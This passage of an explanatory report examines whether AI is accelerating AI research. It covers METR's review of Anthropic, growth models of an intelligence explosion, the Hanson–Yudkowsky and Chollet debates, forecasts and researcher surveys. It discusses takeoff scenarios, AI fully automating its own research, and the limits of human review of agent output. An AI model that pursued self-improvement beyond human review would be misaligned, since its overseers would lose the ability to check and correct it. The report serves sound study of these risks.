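AI's share could be smaller if computing power for experiments also grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI had made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power for training that METR ruled out. In Greenblatt's formula, research speed doubles if researchers become 3.5 times as productive with the same computing power, or if productivity and computing power both double. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the added computing power brings AI's share below 50%.

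That is a good reason to doubt the 80%, but the disagreement is partly about how to divide the credit. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI helped cause the purchase.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much more dramatic conclusion from METR's figures. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument goes:

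1. Models improve because of larger training runs and better methods. AI research speeds up only the methods.
2. For models to improve twice as fast overall, the methods must therefore improve more than twice as fast. For example, if training runs and methods each used to contribute one unit a year, and training runs still contribute one, methods must now contribute three to bring the total from two to four. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
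3. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, which gives 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She suggests about 10 times.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in their Slack polls. The agreement is not very strong evidence, because the polls were informal and the squaring in step 3 magnifies any error in METR's estimate. Tadepalli's point also applies here, because researchers would need a smaller speed-up to produce the same progress if computing power for experiments also grew faster than before.

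### What Anthropic disclosed and redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the questions that matter most, including why it attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

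Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research would be useful to a competitor, but the company also had an interest in what the public learned.

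METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

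Companies can also mislead by rounding. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

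The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra says the company meets it when its models improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

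### What people still do

At Anthropic, people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that the agents now do more of every type, including monitoring training runs and giving technical help, but that high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

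At Anthropic, both people and an automated reviewer check code. The automated reviewer looks for bugs in every proposed change, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Anthropic expects human review to become the main bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

AI can speed up research a lot without being autonomous. Suppose people used to spend 5% of their time choosing what to work on and 95% carrying it out, and AI now does the 95% almost instantly. Research could go 20 times as fast, but it would still stop without the people. Conversely, an AI that worked without any people might be slower than they are. So if AI leads to more code, more experiments or faster gains on benchmarks, each is evidence of RSI in the broad sense, but none shows autonomous RSI.

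Anthropic replies that big new ideas are rare, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does very well. It argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, each person could direct far more work than before. The company also thinks AI may eventually acquire taste, as it did the ability to explain jokes.

METR looked for this kind of autonomy at Anthropic and concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. However, researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

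## Would repeated self-improvement speed up or run down?

If AI takes over AI research, each improvement will add to the effort going into the next, which may also be harder to find. Good assumed the extra effort would outweigh the extra difficulty. Researchers have only recently tried to estimate the two numbers that determine whether he was right.

### A model of the loop

Economists have long used a simple model of how research effort turns into progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to a case in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Let A be the quality of AI software, on a scale where doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Then

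growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The symbols mean the following:

- **c** is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- **λ** is the return to effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower.
- **β** is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces about 30% less growth each time A doubles.

As A rises, research effort increases, which multiplies the growth rate by A^λ, but problems also get harder, which divides it by A^β. So progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and runs down if λ is smaller.

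Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 11 months, and the whole infinite series of doublings (1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + …) takes about 15 years. In the idealised model, A is infinite at the end of that time.

If λ is 0.4 and β is still 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 7% longer than the last. A keeps growing forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

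| Improvement in A, if the first doubling takes a year | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 7.5 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| About 1 million times (20 doublings) | 11 years | 20 years | 42 years |
| Without limit | 15 years | Never | Never |

The first few doublings look much the same in every column, so it would be hard to tell from them alone whether progress was going to explode or fade.

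### What the estimates are worth

Repeated self-improvement would speed up only if the ratio λ/β is above 1. Chan and colleagues, who include Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, use estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of the ratio run from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of training efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. Software improvements alone now double that efficiency about every four and a half months, so progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

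These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range includes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, a crude measure. Computing power grew quickly over those years, so some of the progress they credit to research may have come from that growth. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the ratio.

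The average λ is also surprisingly high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), gives the usual version of the model, in which λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. The conclusion therefore depends much more on the ratio than on λ.

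There is also some evidence from software in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the most detailed study, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, found that the returns may be high enough for this kind of explosive growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

### Why the model has to break

No real quantity becomes infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects A to. Hardware can only run so fast, and researchers have to solve some problems one after another. At some point λ/β must fall below 1, and the curve will flatten into an S shape. Genewein and colleagues add that frictions usually slow this kind of growth long before it nears infinity, but that nobody knows when they would begin to slow AI research.

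The model could still be useful before then. If the limit is a million times today's level, the formula might fit for only a few years and still describe almost all the change that ever happens.

Ord also points to the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the loop takes. A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. With λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of one year, A would double in three months after 20 doublings, and in under nine hours after 100. But a leading model can take three months or more to train. If every doubling needed a newly trained model, growth would have to depart from the formula after about 20 doublings.

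Developers might shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an already trained model, or by finding ways to train with less computing power. Even if they couldn't, progress might keep accelerating, because each generation could bring a bigger improvement than the one before. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

### Bottlenecks

The model assumes that better AI speeds up every part of research. Suppose instead that AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast and the other 10% doesn't change. A 100-day project would then take 10 days for the unchanged part and 0.9 days for the rest, making it about 9 times as fast overall. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the project would be only 10 times as fast. For a 50-fold speed-up, AI would have to do 99% of the work 100 times as fast.

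This kind of bottleneck matters only while AI can't do the slow part. Chan and colleagues describe an economic model by Tom Davidson and others in which growth can still explode if the automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last.

The supply of chips probably won't limit how many AIs can do research, even though adding more chips takes years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

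Those researchers would also need chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Much depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion, but it might if researchers can learn what works from small experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour replaces computing power more easily in AI research than in other fields, and that there is a good chance a shortage of chips would not slow an explosion until its late stages.

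A related worry is that some improvements help only very large models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 has no effect until someone adds more chips.

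How long experiments take can limit progress even when there are plenty of chips. A million agents can test a million ideas in parallel, but if the result of one long experiment determines what the next should be, they all have to wait for it.

**Research taste** may be harder to multiply than labour. In the growth model, enough weak researchers can always match one excellent researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT models. If that implication is wrong, running more copies of an AI with poor taste won't help much. But an AI with slightly better taste might be worth more than any number of extra copies, so the model would underestimate the effect of making AI smarter.

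In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks models will be superhuman at the engineering side of AI within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

Patel replies that AI research depends less on deep new ideas than mathematics does, because AI companies mainly want a recipe that works, while mathematicians want to understand something. He cites an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did, since many researchers already knew about attention, its main ingredient. If other ideas are similarly within reach, persistent agents may find them. But the delay could also show how scarce taste is, since so many capable people knew about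 attention and nobody used it that way for two years.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, meaning that progress would accelerate even if companies added no more people or chips. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate that gaining one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which have taken about 15% more research effort to develop. So the loop sustains itself only if each new point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

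The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Opus 4.8. The best available figure for the productivity gain is fourfold, from Anthropic's staff survey. That is about 9% per point, compounded, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it comes from staff who were using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent points are probably worth more than earlier ones, because a small improvement is more useful in a capable research assistant than in a poor one. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that the returns to research are exactly 1. It would fall to about 11% with the average that Chan and colleagues use, although the two groups define research effort differently.

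### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The dispute began before anyone had such numbers. In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, in what is now called the AI-Foom debate, after "foom", a word for a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might go from below human ability to far above it, perhaps in weeks or less. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average. Had the average been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out.

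In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the question as one about the returns on reinvesting intelligence, meaning how much more able an AI becomes when it uses its abilities to improve itself. His main evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, but humans can do vastly more. Natural selection also kept favouring better brains over the last few million years, and successive improvements did not seem to take longer and longer. He took this as a sign that the returns had not fallen sharply.

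He also thought the history of technology was a poor guide because it showed only weak self-improvement, in which the inventors' brains stay the same. Chip designers would make much faster progress if their own minds ran on the chips they designed.

His evidence from evolution is suggestive, but it is about how much our ancestors' survival and reproduction benefited from better brains. Better brains might have helped a great deal even if each further improvement was much harder to design. Evolution also doesn't get better at designing brains as brains improve, so it isn't an example of the self-improvement loop.

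Hanson expected the gains to be gradual and to spread over many actors. He thought that a mind's abilities come mostly from a large stock of knowledge and many small tricks, with few deep insights. Each project would find some of these and buy or copy the rest. To leave everyone behind, one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. The team did impressive work but didn't leave the rest of the computer industry behind.

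Yudkowsky answered that this, too, was only weak self-improvement. He also doubted that AI systems with very different designs could exchange parts as easily as companies exchange goods.

Hanson estimated that the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, might one day double every month or even every week, though people often remember him as expecting slow change. He expected this growth to come mainly from software copies of human brains. He rejected the idea that a single project could race ahead of everyone else.

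Later events have partly supported both sides. Large language models get their abilities from enormous amounts of human writing, and only organisations with a great deal of money can train the best ones. Several companies are close to the lead, and they learn from one another. This is closer to Hanson's picture. But one general training method produced abilities in law, chemistry and programming, with far less separate work on each than Hanson's emphasis on many small tricks would suggest. The debate was also about what happens once AI can do research without people, which hasn't been tested yet.

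### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in the body of an octopus, for example, might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs seldom achieve exceptional things, and that most of what anyone can do comes from books, tools and other people. He concluded that a slightly smarter AI could not suddenly design a much smarter one, because that would take a whole civilisation, and civilisations improve gradually.

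Chollet added that science already improves itself, because scientists invent instruments and computers that help them do more science. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but in his view the pace of important discoveries has stayed roughly constant.

Yudkowsky returned to the chimpanzee in a reply the same year. A chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn to do science, so the brain must matter a great deal as well as the surroundings. AI companies also give their models unusually good surroundings, including much of what people have written and the software tools that human researchers use.

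Chollet's example of science shows that ideas get harder to find (β is greater than 0). Testing whether λ is greater than β would require a case in which discoveries themselves supplied most of the new researchers, but in science most of the growth in researchers came from population, education and funding. His argument is stronger as a warning about bottlenecks, because even a brilliant AI would depend on chips, experiments and people's permission.

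### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that growth that keeps accelerating until machines far surpass people would be extraordinary, and that supporters of the hypothesis haven't provided the strong evidence such a claim needs. He doubts it because good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the rest, and growth eventually runs into physical limits. Huge increases in computing power have also often brought only steady gains in performance, for instance in the ratings of chess programs. He finds little support for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligence.

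Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, and Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained growth of this kind "a strong assumption". But his evidence about ideas weakens the case for such growth less than it seems to. A standard example is that keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over roughly that period, though, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose more than a millionfold. If the chips had been doing the research, research effort would have grown by far more than a factor of 18.

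Chess ratings are also a poor measure of how much a program has improved. On the usual scale, every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether progress looks steady or explosive often depends on the scale. The growth model depends on how much research the AI can do, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

Much of what Thorstad says is also compatible with a limited explosion. Growth could reach physical limits after a thousandfold improvement, and that might be enough for AI to far surpass human researchers.

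### Recursive criticality

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the balance with a single number. It resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which is how many people each patient infects:

R = χ × a / σ

The symbols mean the following:

- **a** is the recursive gain, or how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research.
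- **χ** is the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives testing, review and training and gets into the next system.
- **σ** is how quickly further progress gets harder.

A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations when R is above 1, and its effect dies away when R is below 1. In the growth model, a equals λ, σ equals β, and χ equals 1. With β at 0.5, R is 1.2 when λ is 0.6 and 0.8 when λ is 0.4. The new element is χ, which falls below 1 when some of the gain is lost. If 20% is lost, for example because people can't review the agents' work fast enough, an R of 1.2 becomes 0.96 and progress runs down.

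R can also change over time. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3 throughout. At first χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, so R is 0.75. As the AI improves, more of its work gets through, and R rises to about 1.06. Then research gets harder, and R falls back to 0.75 by the time the system reaches the level Burtsev labels AGI. The feedback still brings AGI forward from 24 years after the start to 13, and superintelligence from 96 years to 25.

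In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, a is 15 and superintelligence follows AGI by less than six months. When a is 0.5, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner than it would without any feedback. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so these dates are not forecasts. The slowdown at the end follows from Burtsev's assumption of a fixed ceiling, which a new scientific idea might raise.

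His more useful result is that the speed of progress doesn't show whether R is above 1. In the basic version of the model, more money and chips speed everything up but leave R unchanged. So METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled does not settle whether the loop can sustain itself.

Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can cross the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements at the company that made it and 0.4 at its only rival. Each company alone is below the threshold of 1, but across both companies each improvement leads to 1.1 more. The spread of ideas that Hanson expected could then cause an explosion, although no single company would pull far ahead.

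### How forecasters read the evidence in November 2026

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Progress in mathematics changed his mind most. In about two years, AI went from struggling with high-school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He expects AI to improve similarly at AI research, and automated researchers to then make as much progress in a year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

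*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's complaint that most of the work of building AGI lies in deciding what to measure. Patel argues that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also thinks that methods developed for one task, such as the transformer for translation, often work for others.

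Data might be another obstacle. A study Patel helped pay for found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better model designs did. But these data gains came mostly from improved filtering and machine-written text. AI researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it too.

Patel's evidence from mathematics is a good reason to think that AI will soon supply much of the research effort, but a weaker reason to think that this effort will keep producing gains as the easy ideas run out. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the optimists mainly on this second point. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI would improve its own software by many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed supply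 of chips and data. He doesn't think the evidence justifies a higher probability. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil still expects rapid progress. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

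Forecasts of automation are easy to confuse with forecasts of acceleration. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. That could happen without progress speeding up much. In a METR study from August 2025, forecasters instead estimated the chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Both groups answered before most of the evidence from 2026 existed.

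Erdil and Kokotajlo did not think the gap between their estimates was very important. They agreed that even the lower estimate was high enough for the world to need a plan.

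## Why do many researchers reject these aims?

In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, convened a panel of leading researchers to discuss the field's long-term future. The panel's chairs reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). The panel suggested explaining to the public why scientists thought radical outcomes so unlikely, though some members first wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

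Researchers are less united now, but many still reject recursive self-improvement (RSI) or AGI as an aim. Some doubt that it is achievable. Others think it is a bad goal regardless.

### What surveys of researchers have found

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. According to Tech Brew (2025), 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The question gave no date, so researchers who expect AGI centuries from now could have agreed. Four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29% were in favour.

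AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, for a report on the future of AI research. According to a post by Teun van der Weij, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker evidence against AGI than it sounds, because companies also look for new approaches, and finding them is a major aim of automated AI research.

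When asked to choose in the same survey, 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose AGI. The wording may have favoured the first answer, since few people would want to say they don't care about an acceptable balance of risks. Even so, the result suggests that most of these researchers don't share the priority OpenAI set out in its charter.

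Forecasts vary a great deal with the question and with who answers it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she usually does with emails from strangers asking for more work, and she suspected that those who replied were more junior or keener to be heard.

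The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a more recent survey, from April and May 2026, whose panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected it in about 2050. That is two decades later than Patel's forecast, but the survey's definition of AGI is demanding. An AGI must beat the top tenth of professionals at almost all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as they do.

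The panel's short-term forecasts have been too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In the spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably do software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before that survey finished, METR had already measured Mythos Preview at just over three hours. Programming is one of the areas where AI has improved fastest, so the panel might still be right about other human work, but its record is a reason not to rely heavily on the 2050 date.

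### The divide between companies and universities

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about automated AI research to find out why they hold their views, which surveys don't explain. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed everyone who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

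Participants disagreed about whether the path to automating AI research was already fairly clear or whether large obstacles remained. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path. Academics were more divided, and several thought automation would take a conceptual breakthrough. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) counted 21 participants with a clear view, 12 of whom expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

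Many of the doubts were about research ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished between thinking of an experiment and carrying it out, and they often expected thinking of it to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience can't reliably tell which are which. The student added that a model trained on past work will tend to learn what is typical. Two other participants thought that AI would produce ideas easily and that the hard part would be throwing out the bad ones.

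The divide wasn't absolute. One professor thought of AI research as a huge search through the choices that go into training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A company researcher expected gradual change and disliked treating recursive self-improvement as something that will suddenly start working.

The participants had several explanations for the divide:

- **First-hand experience.** A former company researcher said that people inside the companies remember how weak the models were two and four years earlier, and which confident objections from those years turned out to be false.
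- **Self-selection.** People who already believe in the technology leave universities to work on it.
- **Investors.** Companies need to raise money, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.
- **Peer review.** Academics make their reputations partly by finding fault. In the words of one professor, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".
- **Fear of ridicule.** A PhD student said that academics who bring up an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought they also feared losing their funding.

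The academics' caution comes from the field's history. AAAI recounts that the field went through several slumps after promising too much, and that other computer scientists often looked down on it. Before deep learning took off, many people in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and described their work as statistics. They learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. Some leading academics have since broken this habit, for instance by signing a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

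Some of these explanations are better reasons than others to discount somebody's opinion. Self-selection makes agreement within a company much less impressive, because people who disagreed may never have joined. The need to impress investors explains what companies announce better than it explains what their staff told an interviewer anonymously. First-hand experience is real evidence, since company researchers see models months before anyone else does, but it is evidence of how fast AI has improved so far, and can't show whether a model will be able to think of the ideas the PhD student had in mind.

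The difference in experience may also grow. Of the 20 participants who had a clear expectation, ten thought that companies would keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only four expected full public release. The usual reasons were that releasing such a model would help competitors and that serving the public would use up chips needed for research.

Attitudes may also differ between countries. A professor from China said people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Participants who knew the field in Germany and Britain described similar scepticism, but Field and colleagues had too few of them to draw a conclusion.

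The study can't show how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues found participants through related papers and workshops, their own contacts and participants' recommendations. People who consider the subject silly were probably less likely to be invited or to accept. The division over the path to automation is also based on only seven current company researchers and nine academics. Claude, an AI model, sorted their positions into categories from the transcripts.

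Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve RSI, which is not very surprising given how they were chosen. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth, mostly because of technical constraints such as computing power and data. Twenty nevertheless ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so a participant could believe that such research was possible and still not want it.

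The interviews took place before the results of 2026, and some of the milestones that participants named have since come closer. A researcher at a nonprofit wanted to see an AI train a 7-billion-parameter model with almost no help. A-Evolve-Training later ran the final stages of training for a much larger model by itself, but it did not train the model from scratch. The PhD student wanted an AI to invent the next general approach to those final stages and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters. A-Evolve-Training worked at that scale, but it adjusted the data and the method rather than inventing a new approach. A researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously once models became good at judging research ideas in unfamiliar areas, but the models that judged 1,099 research proposals still rated them far too highly.

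### Six traps

A researcher could accept every optimistic forecast and still think that AGI is the wrong thing to aim at. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who include Mitchell, argue that the goal makes it harder for the field to choose its other goals well. They identify six "traps":

1. **Illusion of consensus.** People use one term for different goals and think they agree. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by most economically valuable work, which includes plumbing and nursing, while the forecasting panel's definition leaves out physical work. Two people could both predict AGI by 2035 and have different machines in mind.
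2. **Supercharging bad science.** Vague concepts make it easy to claim success. One paper presented a model that could link objects to their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word that readers associate with a human ability nobody had tested for.
3. **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers treat a choice about values as a technical one. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence looks like pure mathematics, but anyone who uses it to rank machines has also decided which abilities matter most.
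4. **Goal lottery.** Luck and incentives decide which goals people adopt. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips that suited it happened to be widely available, after researchers had neglected it for decades for reasons that turned out to be wrong.
5. **Generality debt.** Developers who have put off deciding what a flexible system is for may test it on a "holistic" benchmark, which is usually a collection of separate tasks that may not include what its users need.
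6. **Normalized exclusion.** The people who will have to live with a technology, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in a contract that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Most people affected by AGI would probably have chosen a different test.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the single goal with many specific ones, and spreading computing power more evenly among approaches. They also want users, the people who label training data, and researchers from other disciplines to help choose the goals. They accept that a problem like climate change may require a shared goal. If AI researchers insist on having one too, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "the support and benefit of human beings".

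One reply is that AGI only needs a better definition. A team at Google DeepMind, for instance, has proposed levels of AGI, similar to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps they describe. But they think people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one grand vision for the whole field, and a more careful definition would not change that. They also think the words "general" and "intelligence" will encourage hype however anyone defines them.

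The goal these critics suggest instead is at least as vague as AGI. They could correctly answer that there are established ways to test whether a particular product helps its users, but no agreed test for AGI. However, this supports pursuing many small goals, and a company could say, as OpenAI does, that it pursues AGI to benefit people.

A more serious weakness is that much of their evidence comes from research unrelated to AGI. One of their examples of exclusion involves a narrow system, image software that mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem was still occurring more than eight years after its discovery. Chasing benchmark scores and the shortage of computing power at universities also affect people who work on speech recognition or medical scans. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say only that talk of AGI makes such problems worse. This is plausible, but they don't measure by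 how much. If the effect is small, giving up AGI as a goal would leave most of the problems in place.

The argument about an illusion of consensus applies less directly to RSI, because building a system that is better at making the next one is a more specific goal than building a system that can do everything. But companies already use "RSI" for anything from a coding assistant to a machine that designs its own successor, so an announcement that RSI has begun could easily produce the same illusion.

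### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres trace the aim of AGI to a group of ideologies, and they object to the ideologies as well as the aim. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which the journal First Monday published in 2024, they name seven:

- **Transhumanism**, **Extropianism** and **Singularitarianism** are the movements behind the early enthusiasm for the Singularity.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, hopes for a future of minds merged with technology and spread through space.
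- **Rationalism** here means the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think better.
- **Effective altruism** is a movement to find out how to do the most good and then do it.
- **Longtermism** holds that people should give great moral weight to the distant future.

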